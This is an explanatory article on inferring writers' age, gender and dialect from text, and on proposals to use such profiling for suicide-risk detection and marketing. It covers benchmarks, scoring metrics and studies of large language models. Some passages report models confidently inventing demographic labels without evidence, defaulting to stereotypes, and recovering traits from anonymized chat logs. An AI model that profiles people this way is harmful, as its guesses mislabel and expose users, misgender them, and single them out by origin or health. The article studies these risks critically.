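# Inferring age, gender and dialect from online text for suicide prevention and marketing

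## What is inferred from text, and for what purposes

Author profiling means predicting a writer's traits, such as age, gender or dialect, from their text. A program compares the text with writing by people whose traits the researchers know, and picks the group whose writing is most similar. Author profiling is a form of attribute inference, which means using text or other data about a person to derive a trait they did not state.

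Zaghouani and Charfi (2018) present *Arap-Tweet*, a collection of 2.4 million tweets in Arabic dialects, and propose an odd pair of uses in one sentence: customer segmentation for business and suicide prevention for healthcare. Customer segmentation means dividing customers into groups that see different messages, products or prices. For suicide prevention, the task is suicide-risk detection, which means estimating from text whether a person may be thinking of suicide or may attempt it.

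### One post, read for clues

Take an invented post:

> omg nan made enough soup for the whole street again lol, revising for maths tmrw so guess what's for breakfast

The maths exam and the grandmother who still cooks for the street suggest that the writer is at school or university. But adults also sit maths exams at night school, and many people over forty write "lol" because they picked it up when they were young.

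Programs infer gender from differences in how often women and men use certain words and punctuation. Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022), who surveyed this research for its use against cybercrime, describe a study of Twitter users in which women were more likely than men to write "omg", emoticons, ellipses and repeated exclamation marks. "Yeah" was one of the few things men were more likely to write. Such tendencies can be weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that women write "omg" twice as often as men. On a site with as many men as women, two in three posts containing "omg" come from women, so a program that guesses "woman" is wrong a third of the time. On a forum where 80% of the members are men, a post containing "omg" is twice as likely to come from a man. Combining clues helps, but people who write "omg" also tend to write "lol", so the second word adds less information than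 it would on its own.

Dialect identification means predicting which regional or social variety of a language a text is in. "Nan", "maths" and "revising" together suggest a British writer, though Australians and Irish people also say "maths" and "nan", and an American who has lived in Leeds for ten years may write all three. Some languages have much clearer clues than English. Zaghouani and Charfi give the sentence "I love reading a lot" in seven Arabic dialects. "A lot" is *barsha* in Tunisian, *awi* in Egyptian and *ktir* in Lebanese, while Algerian and Moroccan share *bezzaf*. They searched Twitter for marker words like these to find users from each region, then had annotators check the profiles by hand. More than 90% belonged to the expected dialect group. Among the rest, the annotators found many people borrowing expressions from other dialects, and some annotators had trouble telling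 Moroccan from Algerian.

### From disputed authorship to a typed question

The techniques come from stylometry, the measurement of writing style. It relies on the assumption that a writer's many small, mostly unconscious choices of wording add up to something like a fingerprint. Peersman and colleagues trace the idea back to the medieval scholastics. Its best-known success concerns the Federalist Papers, essays defending the US Constitution, some of which were of disputed authorship. Researchers counted function words, small grammatical words like "the" and "of", in the disputed essays and compared the counts with those in other texts by the three candidates, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay.

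Author profiling is used to infer what sort of person wrote a text, whereas stylometry had been used to identify the individual author. The early studies mostly used blogs because they were public and bloggers often filled in a profile, which gave researchers the correct answers along with the text. Small words were informative here too. In one of the blog studies that Peersman and colleagues review, older writers used pronouns and words of agreement or refusal less often, and prepositions and determiners more often. Twitter supplied far more text but often no profile information.

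From 2013, a series of text-forensics competitions called PAN gave the field a common benchmark. In these shared tasks, the organisers give every team the same labelled texts, then score the teams' programs on unseen texts. In 2013 and 2014, teams predicted age group and gender from English and Spanish texts. By 2017, the data included Arabic from North Africa, Egypt, the Levant and the Gulf, and teams also predicted dialect.

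All of these systems needed labelled examples and someone able to train a program on them, but large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not. A user can paste in a post, ask in ordinary words how old the writer probably is, and get an answer, usually with reasons. These models can also use the meaning of a post, as with the exam and the grandmother above, whereas the older programs mostly counted words and characters.

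### The health proposal

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the usual source for the scale of the problem. By the estimates in WHO's *World mental health today* (2025), 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, a little over one in every hundred deaths. (WHO (2026) released a newer round of its general health estimates, running to 2023, on 2 October 2026; the figures by age and sex here are for 2021.)

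Suicide accounts for about 8% of all deaths among people aged 15 to 29. It is the second leading cause of death for women of that age and the third for men, and 56% of all suicides happen before the age of 50. Yet the suicide rate among people over 70 is more than twice the rate among those aged 30 to 49. Suicide ranks high among the young partly because young people seldom die of other causes, so its rank is a poor guide to who is most at risk.

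Suicide also varies by sex, with more deaths among men and more attempts among women. Men die by suicide at 12.3 per 100,000 a year and women at 5.6, according to *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a summary of WHO's figures by the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP). The gap is wider in high-income countries, at more than three to one. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* (Weaver, Bertolacci and colleagues, 2025) uses separate estimates, which put deaths in 2021 at 519,000 among males and 227,000 among females. It reports that attempts needing medical care were consistently more common among females in every region. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, also reports more attempts among women there, and a death rate 3.7 times as high among men.

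The reversal matters for anyone building a detector because suicide deaths and attempts are different targets with different typical cases, and WHO estimates that there are more than 20 attempts for every death.

Some of the figures are also uncertain. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* page, only 86 of 183 member states have death records good enough to use directly. WHO relies on modelling for the other 97, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides. Under-reporting is probably worse for suicide than for most causes of death, since some countries treat suicidal behaviour as a crime.

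In *Multi-Task Learning for Mental Health using Social Media Text*, Benton, Mitchell and Hovy argue for analysing what people post. Clinicians rely on what patients tell them and on impressions from short sessions, and it often stays unclear when someone is at risk. Many of the same people write on social media, and a program that reads their posts could supplement the clinician's judgement and support a request for more care. The larger hope is that software might find people whom no health service knows about, since people post whether or not they ever see a clinician. Early identification of people at risk, with care and follow-up, is already one of the four strategies that WHO urges on governments.

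Benton and colleagues describe their work as a test of a method for a well-defined clinical setting, and they warn against using the results to assess mental health on social media in general. They did not publish the words and features their model relied on because they saw a danger that others would use such a model to single people out.

### The marketing proposal

Online shops often know what people think of a product without knowing who they are. In his master's thesis, *Social Media Analysis Based on Semanticity of Streaming and Batch Data*, Barathi Ganesh (2015) argues that if software can work out the age and gender of people who leave reviews on blogs and shopping sites, the owner can see which products each group likes and adjust the business to suit. Social networks can likewise use this information to choose which applications and advertisements to show. Zaghouani and Charfi note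 that Twitter profiles had no field for age or gender, and users usually left both out.

These works offer little evidence that inferring such traits helps with suicide prevention or marketing. Zaghouani and Charfi mention both uses in one sentence and test neither; their data came from a cyber-security project. Barathi Ganesh tested how accurately a program infers age and gender, but not whether knowing them increases a shop's sales.

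### Traits and states

Both proposals combine two kinds of inference. Age, gender and dialect are traits that stay the same or change slowly, so a post from last year is about as good a clue as one from today, and one can check the answer by asking the person. Suicide risk and the intention to buy something are states that can change within days or hours. The person may not know or say what state they are in, and a correct guess made a month late is of little use.

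Benton and colleagues trained one program to predict gender and several mental health conditions together. Learning gender seemed to help it predict the conditions a little, though the gain was not statistically significant for most of them. Learning the conditions did not help it predict gender. They concluded that predicting gender is "qualitatively different" from predicting the conditions, because the signs of anxiety resemble the signs of depression far more than they resemble the signs of being male.

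The suicide label falls between a lasting trait and a temporary state. It marks Twitter users who had attempted suicide, and the program read each user's entire posting history, an average of 3,521 tweets per user across the dataset. Because a past attempt remains true of someone every week afterwards, a program that learns to recognise it learns something closer to a trait, and may be unable to tell that person's worst week from an ordinary one.

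Gender inferred from text, by itself, barely changes the estimate of any one person's suicide risk, as a rough calculation from WHO's rates shows. Those rates are 12.3 per 100,000 a year for men and 5.6 for women, a ratio of 2.2 to 1. Suppose a program labels gender correctly 80% of the time, about what one of the blog studies achieved, in a population that is half men, and suppose its mistakes are equally common among people at risk and people who are not. The people it labels men will then die by suicide at about 11.0 per 100,000 a year (0.8 × 12.3 + 0.2 × 5.6) and those it labels women at about 6.9, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. In both groups, more than 99.98% of people will not die by suicide that year. Gender might still help a program interpret other clues, if men and women express distress in different words.

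Treating demographics as a guide to a person's current needs does less harm in marketing than in suicide prevention. Knowing that a reviewer is probably a woman of about thirty does little to predict whether she wants running shoes this week. A search for running shoes in her size is a much better predictor, and using it doesn't require inferring her age or gender.

### What the traits give away

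Age and gender can be sensitive attributes, which are traits whose disclosure or misuse can harm a person. Age is sensitive when the writer is a minor, and gender is sensitive when the writer has not told others about their gender identity. Otherwise, either trait alone seems harmless, since it is often visible in person, routinely requested on forms and shared by many millions of people. Combining traits makes the group smaller. Arap-Tweet has three age bands, two genders and eleven regions, which makes 66 cells, and the project's stated forensic aim was to narrow down who might have sent a threatening message. The same cells would also be useful for marketing.

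Dialect can reveal more, because it can act as a proxy for ethnic or national origin. The labels in Arap-Tweet include Tunisian, Sudanese, Syrian and Palestinian, which are also names of nationalities or peoples. A company that sorts customers by such labels is in effect sorting them by origin, even if its database has no "ethnicity" column. The same is true of any variety spoken mainly by one ethnic community, such as African American English in the United States. EU data-protection law protects ethnic origin and health most strictly, as special category data, so a program that infers dialect to estimate suicide risk comes close to processing both. The proxy also fails for some people, such as a child of migrants who writes in a parent's dialect but holds another passport, and a wrong guess about origin can do as much harm as a correct one.

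### How to score a detector

The measures researchers use for these programs are easiest to understand through a small invented example, in which 10 of 100 people have the condition a program is meant to detect.

| | Has the condition | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Program does not flag | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the condition, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the program flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag, here 72 of 90, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 8 of 26, or 31%. So although the program's sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy are all 80%, more than two thirds of the people it flags are not true cases. A program that flagged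 nobody would be 90% accurate but would find none of the true cases.

F1 is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity. It ranges from 0 to 1 and, when the two values differ, is closer to the lower value than to the higher one. In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.31 × 0.80 / (0.31 + 0.80), or 0.45.

Most programs give each person a score, and someone then picks the cut-off above which to flag people. AUC needs no cut-off because it is the probability that a random true case scores above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of a case and a non-case. If the program's only scores are "flag" and "no flag", the case scores higher in 8 × 72 = 576 pairs and ties in 288. If each tie counts as half a win, the AUC is (576 + 144) / 900 = 0.80.

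Positive predictive value and F1 depend on how common the condition is in the test set, while AUC, sensitivity and specificity do not depend on it directly. Studies in this field often compare cases with matched controls, who are users chosen to resemble the cases in traits such as age and gender. Benton and colleagues matched theirs by gender, and 1,208 of their 9,611 users, about one in eight, had attempted suicide. They report AUC, along with sensitivity at 90% specificity, because a false alarm can cause a patient needless stress. Any positive predictive value from these data would hold only for a population in which about one person in eight is a case.

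## How age, gender and dialect are inferred from text

Most author profiling systems work in five steps. Researchers collect posts, label the people who wrote them, turn the text into numbers, train a program to score those numbers, and combine the scores of many posts into one prediction per person. A 2019 competition on Arabic tweets is a good example because every team predicted age, gender and dialect for the same 720 people. Large language models can predict these traits without this training, but they make some different mistakes.

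### Collecting posts and labelling the writers

The competition used an enlarged version of Arap-Tweet, the corpus that Zaghouani and Charfi built by searching Twitter for dialect words. They accepted only accounts with at least 2,000 tweets, most of them in the relevant dialect, and left out organisations and people who wrote mainly in Standard Arabic, English or French.

The annotators then had to determine the age and gender of each account's owner. They usually took gender from the person's name or profile photo. For age, they looked for a graduation year on LinkedIn or Facebook, guessed from the photo, and ran the photo through How-Old.net, a Microsoft website that estimated age from a face. When they could not decide, they dropped the person and picked someone else.

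To check the labels, three annotators independently labelled the same 110 accounts. Zaghouani and Charfi measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.95 for gender, 0.92 for dialect and 0.80 for age.

Annotators can agree and still be wrong, for instance when they all judge a user's age from the same outdated photo. *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age*, by O'Connor, Golder and colleagues, describes a study that checked crowdworkers' judgements of Twitter users against sources such as LinkedIn profiles and the electoral roll. The crowdworkers were right about gender 86% of the time but about age only 61% of the time, so a program trained on labels like these partly learns to predict how old people look to strangers.

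### Turning text into numbers

The usual method is to count n-grams. A word n-gram is a run of n words, so "soup for the" is a word 3-gram. A character n-gram is a run of n characters, so "revising" contains the character 3-grams "rev", "evi", "vis" and so on. Each text becomes a long list of counts, most of them zero.

Character n-grams are useful because parts of words carry information too. In Zaghouani and Charfi's sample sentence, "I love" is *nhebb* in Tunisian and Algerian but *baheb* in Egyptian. The prefixes differ, and they appear on many other verbs, so a program can use them to infer dialect even from a verb that was not in its training data.

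Teams first have to decide what text to discard. In the 2019 competition, seven teams deleted stop words, the very common small words that many text programs treat as noise. The winning team used them as features, as stylometrists had done with the Federalist Papers.

Newer systems replace the counts with learned representations. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, learned by filling in blanked-out words in a large body of text. It turns each word into a list of several hundred numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and words with similar uses get similar numbers. Researchers then fine-tune BERT by continuing its training on labelled examples of their task.

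### Scoring a post

Most teams used a linear classifier. It has a weight for every pairing of a class with a feature, and the score of a class is a weighted sum:

score(c) = b(c) + w(c,1) × x(1) + w(c,2) × x(2) + … + w(c,n) × x(n)

Here x(1) to x(n) are the feature counts of the post, w(c,1) is how strongly the first feature indicates class c, and b(c) is a starting value for class c that doesn't depend on the post. The program picks the class with the highest score.

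Suppose a program must choose between three dialects, all the starting values are zero, and the post contains *nhebb* and *barsha* ("a lot") once each. The weights in this example are invented.

| Feature | Tunisian | Algerian | Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nhebb* | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| *barsha* | 3.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Score | 4.0 | 0.0 | −2.5 |

The word *nhebb* rules out Egyptian but fits both Tunisian and Algerian, and *barsha* identifies the text as Tunisian. Programs commonly turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Here, Tunisian gets a probability of 98%.

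Training sets the weights. Support vector machines, the most popular method in the competition, use the weights that separate the classes by the widest margin. Logistic regression uses the weights that make the correct labels of the training examples most probable. Fine-tuned BERT models normally end in a similar linear layer, which applies weights to numbers BERT computes from the text instead of to counts.

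### Combining posts into one verdict

A single tweet rarely contains enough clues, so systems pool many of them. One way is to join all of a person's posts into one long text and score it once. Another is to score each post and let the posts vote, as Zhang and Abdul-Mageed (2019), in *BERT-Based Arabic Social Media Author Profiling*, did with 100 tweets per user. They counted only the votes of tweets on which the program was confident:

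votes(c) = the number of the user's tweets for which c is the most probable class and has a probability of at least t

The user gets the class with the most votes. The threshold t keeps tweets with no useful clues, such as "good morning", from outvoting the few that have them. Zhang and Abdul-Mageed tried values of t from 0.00 to 0.99 and kept the one that worked best on 225 users held back from training.

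### The 2019 competition

In *Overview of the Track on Author Profiling and Deception Detection in Arabic*, Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2019) describe APDA, a competition they organised. Thirteen teams entered the author profiling task. They trained their programs on 2,250 users and predicted the gender, age band and dialect of another 720, with 100 tweets per user. The data covered two genders, three age bands (under 25, 25 to 34, and 35 and above) and 15 dialects, with every combination equally common. Teams were ranked by joint accuracy, the share of users for whom all three predictions were right.

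The winning system was a support vector machine that used word n-grams, character n-grams and function words.

| Trait | Random guessing | Winning system | Users it got wrong, of 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.0% | 79.4% | 148 |
| Age | 33.3% | 58.6% | 298 |
| Dialect | 6.7% | 97.2% | 20 |
| All three | 1.1% | 45.6% | 392 |

The system got all three traits right for 45.6% of users. If its mistakes on the three traits were independent, this figure would be the product of the three separate accuracies, 0.7944 × 0.5861 × 0.9722 = 45.3%, which is almost the same. It could have been as high as 58.6% if the system had also got the age wrong for every user whose gender or dialect it got wrong. So the errors were not concentrated in a small group of hard-to-classify users, and anyone who uses the three traits together has to accept the errors of all three.

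A different team had the highest accuracy for each trait, with 81.9% for gender, 62.5% for age and 97.8% for dialect. If its errors were independent, a system that matched all three results would identify all three traits correctly for only about half of users. The team with the best result for age was close to chance on gender, at 51.1%, and got all three traits right for 31% of users.

In this competition, the older methods beat the neural networks. Zhang and Abdul-Mageed's best BERT entry reached a joint accuracy of 41.0%, and two entries that used an LSTM, another kind of neural network, came close to last. BERT was trained on Arabic from Wikipedia, which is much more formal than dialect tweets, and this may partly explain its lower accuracy.

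### Why pooling helps with dialect more than with age

Zhang and Abdul-Mageed reported accuracy both for single tweets and for whole users, on the 225 users they had held back.

| Trait | One tweet | 100 tweets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 42.4% | 96.0% | 53.6 points |
| Gender | 60.3% | 80.0% | 19.7 points |
| Age | 45.6% | 55.6% | 9.9 points |

Pooling a user's tweets removes errors that vary from one tweet to the next. If each tweet gave the right gender 60.3% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote of 100 tweets would be right for about 98% of users. The same calculation for age gives about 97%, if the wrong votes split evenly between the two wrong age bands. The actual accuracy was 80% for gender and 56% for age, so the errors were far from independent.

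Pooling a person's posts cannot remove an error that all of them share. Suppose the program identifies gender correctly from 65% of tweets for four users in five, but from only 41% for the remaining fifth, whose writing resembles that of the other gender in the training data. Average accuracy per tweet would be about 60%. With 100 tweets each, a majority vote would be right for nearly everyone in the larger group and wrong for nearly everyone in the smaller one, so accuracy per user would be about 80%, much like the real result. Pooling a thousand tweets per user would not improve accuracy, and would make the wrong verdicts look more certain.

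Dialect probably gains so much from combining a person's tweets because its clues are rare but decisive. Many tweets contain no dialect word, and the program's guesses for these are spread over 15 classes, often with low confidence. A few tweets with *barsha* are therefore enough to win the vote. Age has few clues of that kind. Age bands also divide a continuous scale, so a person of 24 and a person of 26 belong to different classes although they may write the same way, and more tweets from either will not change that.

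### Why accuracy is lower outside the benchmark

The 97% for dialect is partly due to how Zaghouani and Charfi searched for users, since everyone they found uses dialect words, usually often. The test leaves out people who tweet mostly in Standard Arabic or only a few times a year. It also leaves out people whose age or gender the annotators could not work out, who may be the hardest for a program to classify too.

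The test data also differs from Twitter in having equal numbers of women and men. O'Connor and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.5% of Twitter users were women in January 2021. Suppose a program correctly labels 79.4% of women and 79.4% of men, matching the winning system's average accuracy. Of the users it labels as women, 21% would be men in the balanced test and 36% would be men on Twitter as a whole.

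Test scores also rise when the same people appear in the training and test data. In *Sentence-Level BERT and Multi-Task Learning of Age and Gender in Social Media*, Abdul-Mageed, Zhang and colleagues (2019) shuffled 1.6 million tweets from Arap-Tweet before splitting them, so one person's tweets could appear in both sets. BERT was right about age for 51.4% of single tweets and about gender for 65.3%. Always guessing the most common category gives 35.5% for age and 53.5% for gender. Zhang and Abdul-Mageed, who kept the users separate, got 45.6% and 60.3% with the same kind of model. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues had about six times as much training data, which may explain some of the gap. But a model can also do well on a shuffled test by learning each person's favourite topics and phrases, which doesn't help it classify new people.

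A change of genre or platform is harder to allow for, because few studies test it. O'Connor and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, published since 2017, that predicted the gender or age of Twitter users. Reported accuracy ranged from 51% to 97% for gender and from 43% to 86% for age. The 97% came from a system that also ran face-analysis software on profile photos, so it doesn't show how accurate text alone can be. Results for age depend heavily on the age bands used. One study that only separated teenagers from adults reported an F1 of 0.94, while another with five bands reported an accuracy of 43% to 55%. One team tested its models on a second dataset, and all but two performed worse. Four of the ten studies that used off-the-shelf software did not check its accuracy.

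Short texts can give only weak evidence of a writer's gender. In *Too good to be true?*, a study by van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill (2020), 789 British adults reported their age and gender, then each wrote about 120 words on their current thoughts and about 120 words of abuse aimed at a politician. The best program identified gender correctly for 64% of the ordinary texts, no better than always guessing "man", since 64% of the participants were men. It reached 70% on the abusive texts.

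Age predictions were off by 9 years on the ordinary texts and 10 on the abusive ones. If the ages followed a bell curve, guessing the average age, 37, for everyone would have been off by roughly 10 years. The study did find real differences in style, such as women using more pronouns in both kinds of text, but a statistically solid difference between group averages can still be of little use for judging one person.

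### Binary gender labels

All the studies that O'Connor and colleagues reviewed treated gender as male or female, and so did the competition. A program with only these two classes cannot classify a non-binary person correctly. Its probabilities for "man" and "woman" add up to 100%, so even a post with no clues gets one of the two labels. The accuracy figures do not show this error, because everyone in the test data is labeled male or female.

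Annotators' labels cause a related problem for transgender people. In Arap-Tweet, annotators inferred gender mostly from names and photos, so they would label a trans woman "male" if she had not changed her public profile. A program that correctly predicted "female" from her writing would be marked wrong, while one that learned to reproduce the annotators' labels would misgender her and be marked correct.

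Developers can have a program output "unknown" when confidence is low, which reduces misgendering but leaves more people without a label. Adding a non-binary class is riskier because it requires training examples from people who have disclosed their gender identity, and the finished program could identify non-binary people who have not. Developers can avoid both misgendering people and revealing their identity by asking them their gender or not using gender at all.

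### Race and ethnicity

The errors are especially uneven when researchers infer race or ethnicity, for which dialect can serve as a proxy. *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users*, a review by Golder, Stevens and colleagues, covers 67 studies, most of them American, that used names, photos, locations or language. Accuracy, where measured, ranged from 45% to 93% and was significantly lower for people of colour. One system that used surnames correctly classified 94% of White users and 33% of Black users.

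High overall accuracy can hide such a gap when most users are White. When two studies trained on balanced data, so that the program could not do well just by favouring the majority, accuracy fell from 83% to 41% in one and from 84% to 68% in the other. People also have trouble with some groups. In a study that compared human coders' labels with census data, the coders were right about Black and White users 90% of the time, but about Hispanic and Asian users only 45% to 60% of the time. Golder and colleagues concluded that only the labels people give themselves seem reliable. They were particularly concerned that researchers had used features such as slang or African American English as signs of race without checking that they worked.

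### Large language models and chat histories

Large language models can infer age, gender and dialect without labelled examples because they have already learned a good deal during general training about how people live and write.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this on complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated along with their age, gender and country. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, first to remove every message in which it found a statement like "I am 25" or "as a mother", and then to predict the traits from the remaining messages.

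Zaman and Garimella report weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of each class in proportion to class size. They compared Llama with always guessing the most common class, and with a model they trained on features of the text using XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.

| Trait | Most common class | XGBoost | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, four bands | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
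| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

Deleting what people say about themselves does not make a chat history anonymous. Llama's gain over the older method was large for country and very small for age. Country was also easier to infer than it sounds, because the text still contained other clues, such as local slang, currencies and, for many Brazilians, the Portuguese language.

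The errors mainly affected people who did not fit a stereotype. Llama correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age band. It correctly identified the nationality of 95% of the Indians but only 53% of the Pakistanis. When it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or Britain 113 times out of 124.

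Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the short explanations that the model gave with its answers. The model often took technical questions as a sign of a man or a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of youth. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached an answer, but these explanations match the model's errors.

They also report that the model typically settled on the right gender within the first 5% of a person's history. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because a model that defaults to "man" is immediately right about every man, whatever the messages contain. The typical figure was 20% for the women it classified correctly, and 70% for age.

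In a subgroup of 212 Indian users, Llama also guessed religion, with an F1 of 0.71 from chat histories and 0.83 from YouTube searches. Always answering "Hindu" would probably score well too, since most Indians are Hindu. Chats were better than searches for guessing age and education, but worse for religion and income.

### Better results on long Reddit histories

Models have been more accurate in other tests. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to infer the age and sex of 208 Reddit users who had stated both on the site. The users averaged 450 comments each, and the researchers removed comments that directly gave their age or sex. The system was right about age for 80.8% of users and about sex for 88.5%. Giving GPT-4o each user's whole history was more accurate, at 92.1% for the two traits together, but it failed on seven users whose histories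 were too long.

Part of the gap from the ChatGPT study comes from scoring. Khan and colleagues counted an age range as correct if it contained the true age, which is more lenient than choosing between four fixed bands. They also studied different users, on a site where comments may contain more stories about school, work and family than chatbot requests do.

The evidence was also concentrated in a few comments. The system cited the comments behind each guess, typically about 3% of a user's total. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only those comments, it was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random comments. In the voting method, by contrast, every tweet adds a little evidence. Because one mention of a twentieth school reunion can matter more than hundreds of posts about football, some proposed defences rewrite only the most revealing posts.

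### A teenager who writes formally

When a text contains no obvious clue to its writer's age or gender, a model has to rely on style, which can mislead. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The writers were a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer was the most formal and cautious, and the 45-year-old's included a joke about ice hockey tickets.

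Random matching would attribute the boy's answer to an adult 67% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so in 8% of trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 50%, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o in 81%, and DeepSeek V4 in 90%. The last three did no better than chance over the whole task, though their average stated confidence was between 73% and 88%. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the answer was wrong, so a company could not use it to decide which guesses to trust.

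The models did much worse when Lee removed the three options and asked for an age. The best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came within three years of the boy's age in 33% of trials, and Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 never did. Small changes to the prompt also affected accuracy on the matching task. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when Lee added that the answers came from a community-college exam. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84% when the prompt included a reminder that writers adapt their style to their reader.

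Three texts cannot show how often models misjudge age, and Lee chose these because the youngest writer sounded the oldest. Lee also did not compare the models with human readers, many of whom might make the same mistake. But teenagers do write formally, especially to teachers and officials, and a service such as ChatGPT that uses age prediction to decide who gets the protections meant for minors could withhold them from a teenager it mistakes for an adult.

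### Guessing without evidence

Some texts contain no clues about the writer, and a model should then decline to guess. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the asker's gender, race, social status, location and education. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 gave an answer nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed "male" for 157 of the questions and "female" for 53. Across the models, the usual guess was a White, well-educated man with a high income who lived in a city.

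The prompt told the models to infer these traits, so the test partly measures how readily they follow a bad instruction. But a company that wanted to sort its customers would give a similar instruction and get a full set of labels with no sign that they were invented.

Panda and colleagues also looked at whether a model's guess about the asker's gender affects its ordinary answers. They compared its normal answer to a question with the answers it gave when told that the asker was a man or a woman. In the three models they tested, the normal answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed "male", for example, the average distance was 0.93 to the version for a man and 0.96 to the version for a woman.

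Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient removed almost all their guesses about gender and race. Some models still guessed education, and Claude 3.5 Haiku also guessed social status and location.

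## What age, gender and dialect add to suicide-risk detection

Researchers build suicide-risk detectors much as they build author profiling systems, but the labels are less reliable. An annotator can often check someone's age or gender against a profile, but cannot look up whether that person was suicidal at a given time. Researchers therefore train every detector on a stand-in for suicide risk, such as a public statement, a reader's judgement or a doctor's note, and its accuracy figures measure how well it predicts the stand-in.

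### What the labels record

The easiest labels to collect come from people who write about their own history. Benton and colleagues used Twitter users who had publicly stated a diagnosis or a past suicide attempt. They removed direct mentions of these from the text so that the program could not score well just by finding them.

*CARMA* (Mankarious and Zirikly, 2025) automated the search for self-reported diagnoses in Arabic Reddit posts. The program looks for a phrase like "I was diagnosed with" within 40 characters of the name of a condition. In a manual check of 100 matches, 83 were correct, and most of the others described somebody else's diagnosis or denied having one. The suicide keywords cover suicidal thoughts as well as suicide itself, so the label mixes people who have had such thoughts with people who have made an attempt. Only 36 users received this label.

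Self-reports of suicide attempts identify only people who survived and were willing to talk about the attempt in public. They miss people who died at their first attempt. They also miss people who told nobody, whom social media screening might reach when clinics do not. Some of these people are probably in the comparison group, labelled as unaffected.

Other researchers ask trained readers to rate posts. In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) had two annotators apply the definitions from a standard clinical interview to posts on a Dutch youth forum. On the first 100 posts, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66, compared with 0.95 for gender in Arap-Tweet. They resolved their disagreements through discussion, and one of them rated the remaining posts. Such ratings record only what a careful reader sees in a post, so they can miss people at risk who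 write only about unrelated subjects.

Datasets built from clinical records have limits too, even though a clinician has met the patient. *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examines one widely available dataset, ScAN, which covers 12,759 notes on 669 patients at a Boston hospital. Its creators selected hospital stays by billing codes associated with suicide, which capture about 19% of attempts and 3% of cases of suicidal thinking, by one estimate the paper cites. One annotator labelled the notes, and a physician independently reviewed 2.6% of them.

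The labels also lose information about time and doubt. Garg and colleagues found wording that referred to the past in 28% of the passages that ScAN marks as showing present suicidal thoughts. A program built on the data also merged the "unsure" cases with the negative ones. Garg and colleagues expect detectors trained this way to mistake history for current danger, though they did not train one to test this.

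### From posts to a score for a person

Detectors turn a user's many posts into one score in several ways. Benton and colleagues represented each user's whole Twitter history as the relative frequencies of common sequences of one to five characters. This ignores the order of the posts, so a bad week three years ago counts as much as a recent one.

Another method is to score each post and then combine the scores, as in the voting methods for author profiling. Blum and colleagues instead kept the posts in sequence. A Dutch version of BERT turns each of up to 30 posts and replies into a list of numbers. An LSTM network then processes these lists in order, and an attention layer gives more weight to the most informative ones. A last layer combines the result with the titles and tags of the threads where the person was active, and outputs a score.

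Blum and colleagues report a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, 0.5 for guessing) of 0.65 when the program had only a person's latest post or reply. Accuracy rose with more posts but levelled off at about 0.72 with 15. Half of the forum's users had written three or fewer, so the program has little text to use for most people.

### Choosing whom to compare

Age and gender most often affect a detector before training, when researchers choose the comparison group. In *Fusing Visual, Textual and Connectivity Clues for Studying Mental Health* (2019), a study of depression on Twitter, the median age was 17 among the depressed users who gave their age and 19 among the controls who did. Unless researchers match the two groups by age, a program trained on them could score above chance by detecting age instead of signs of depression.

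Matching also makes it impossible to measure how well the traits alone predict suicide risk. In a population that is half men, about 69% of the people who die by suicide would be men, based on WHO's rates. A program given only each person's gender would have an AUC of 0.59 for predicting suicide deaths. If it inferred gender with 80% accuracy, its AUC would be 0.56. In a test set with gender-matched controls, its AUC would be exactly 0.5, because men would be as common among the controls as among the cases.

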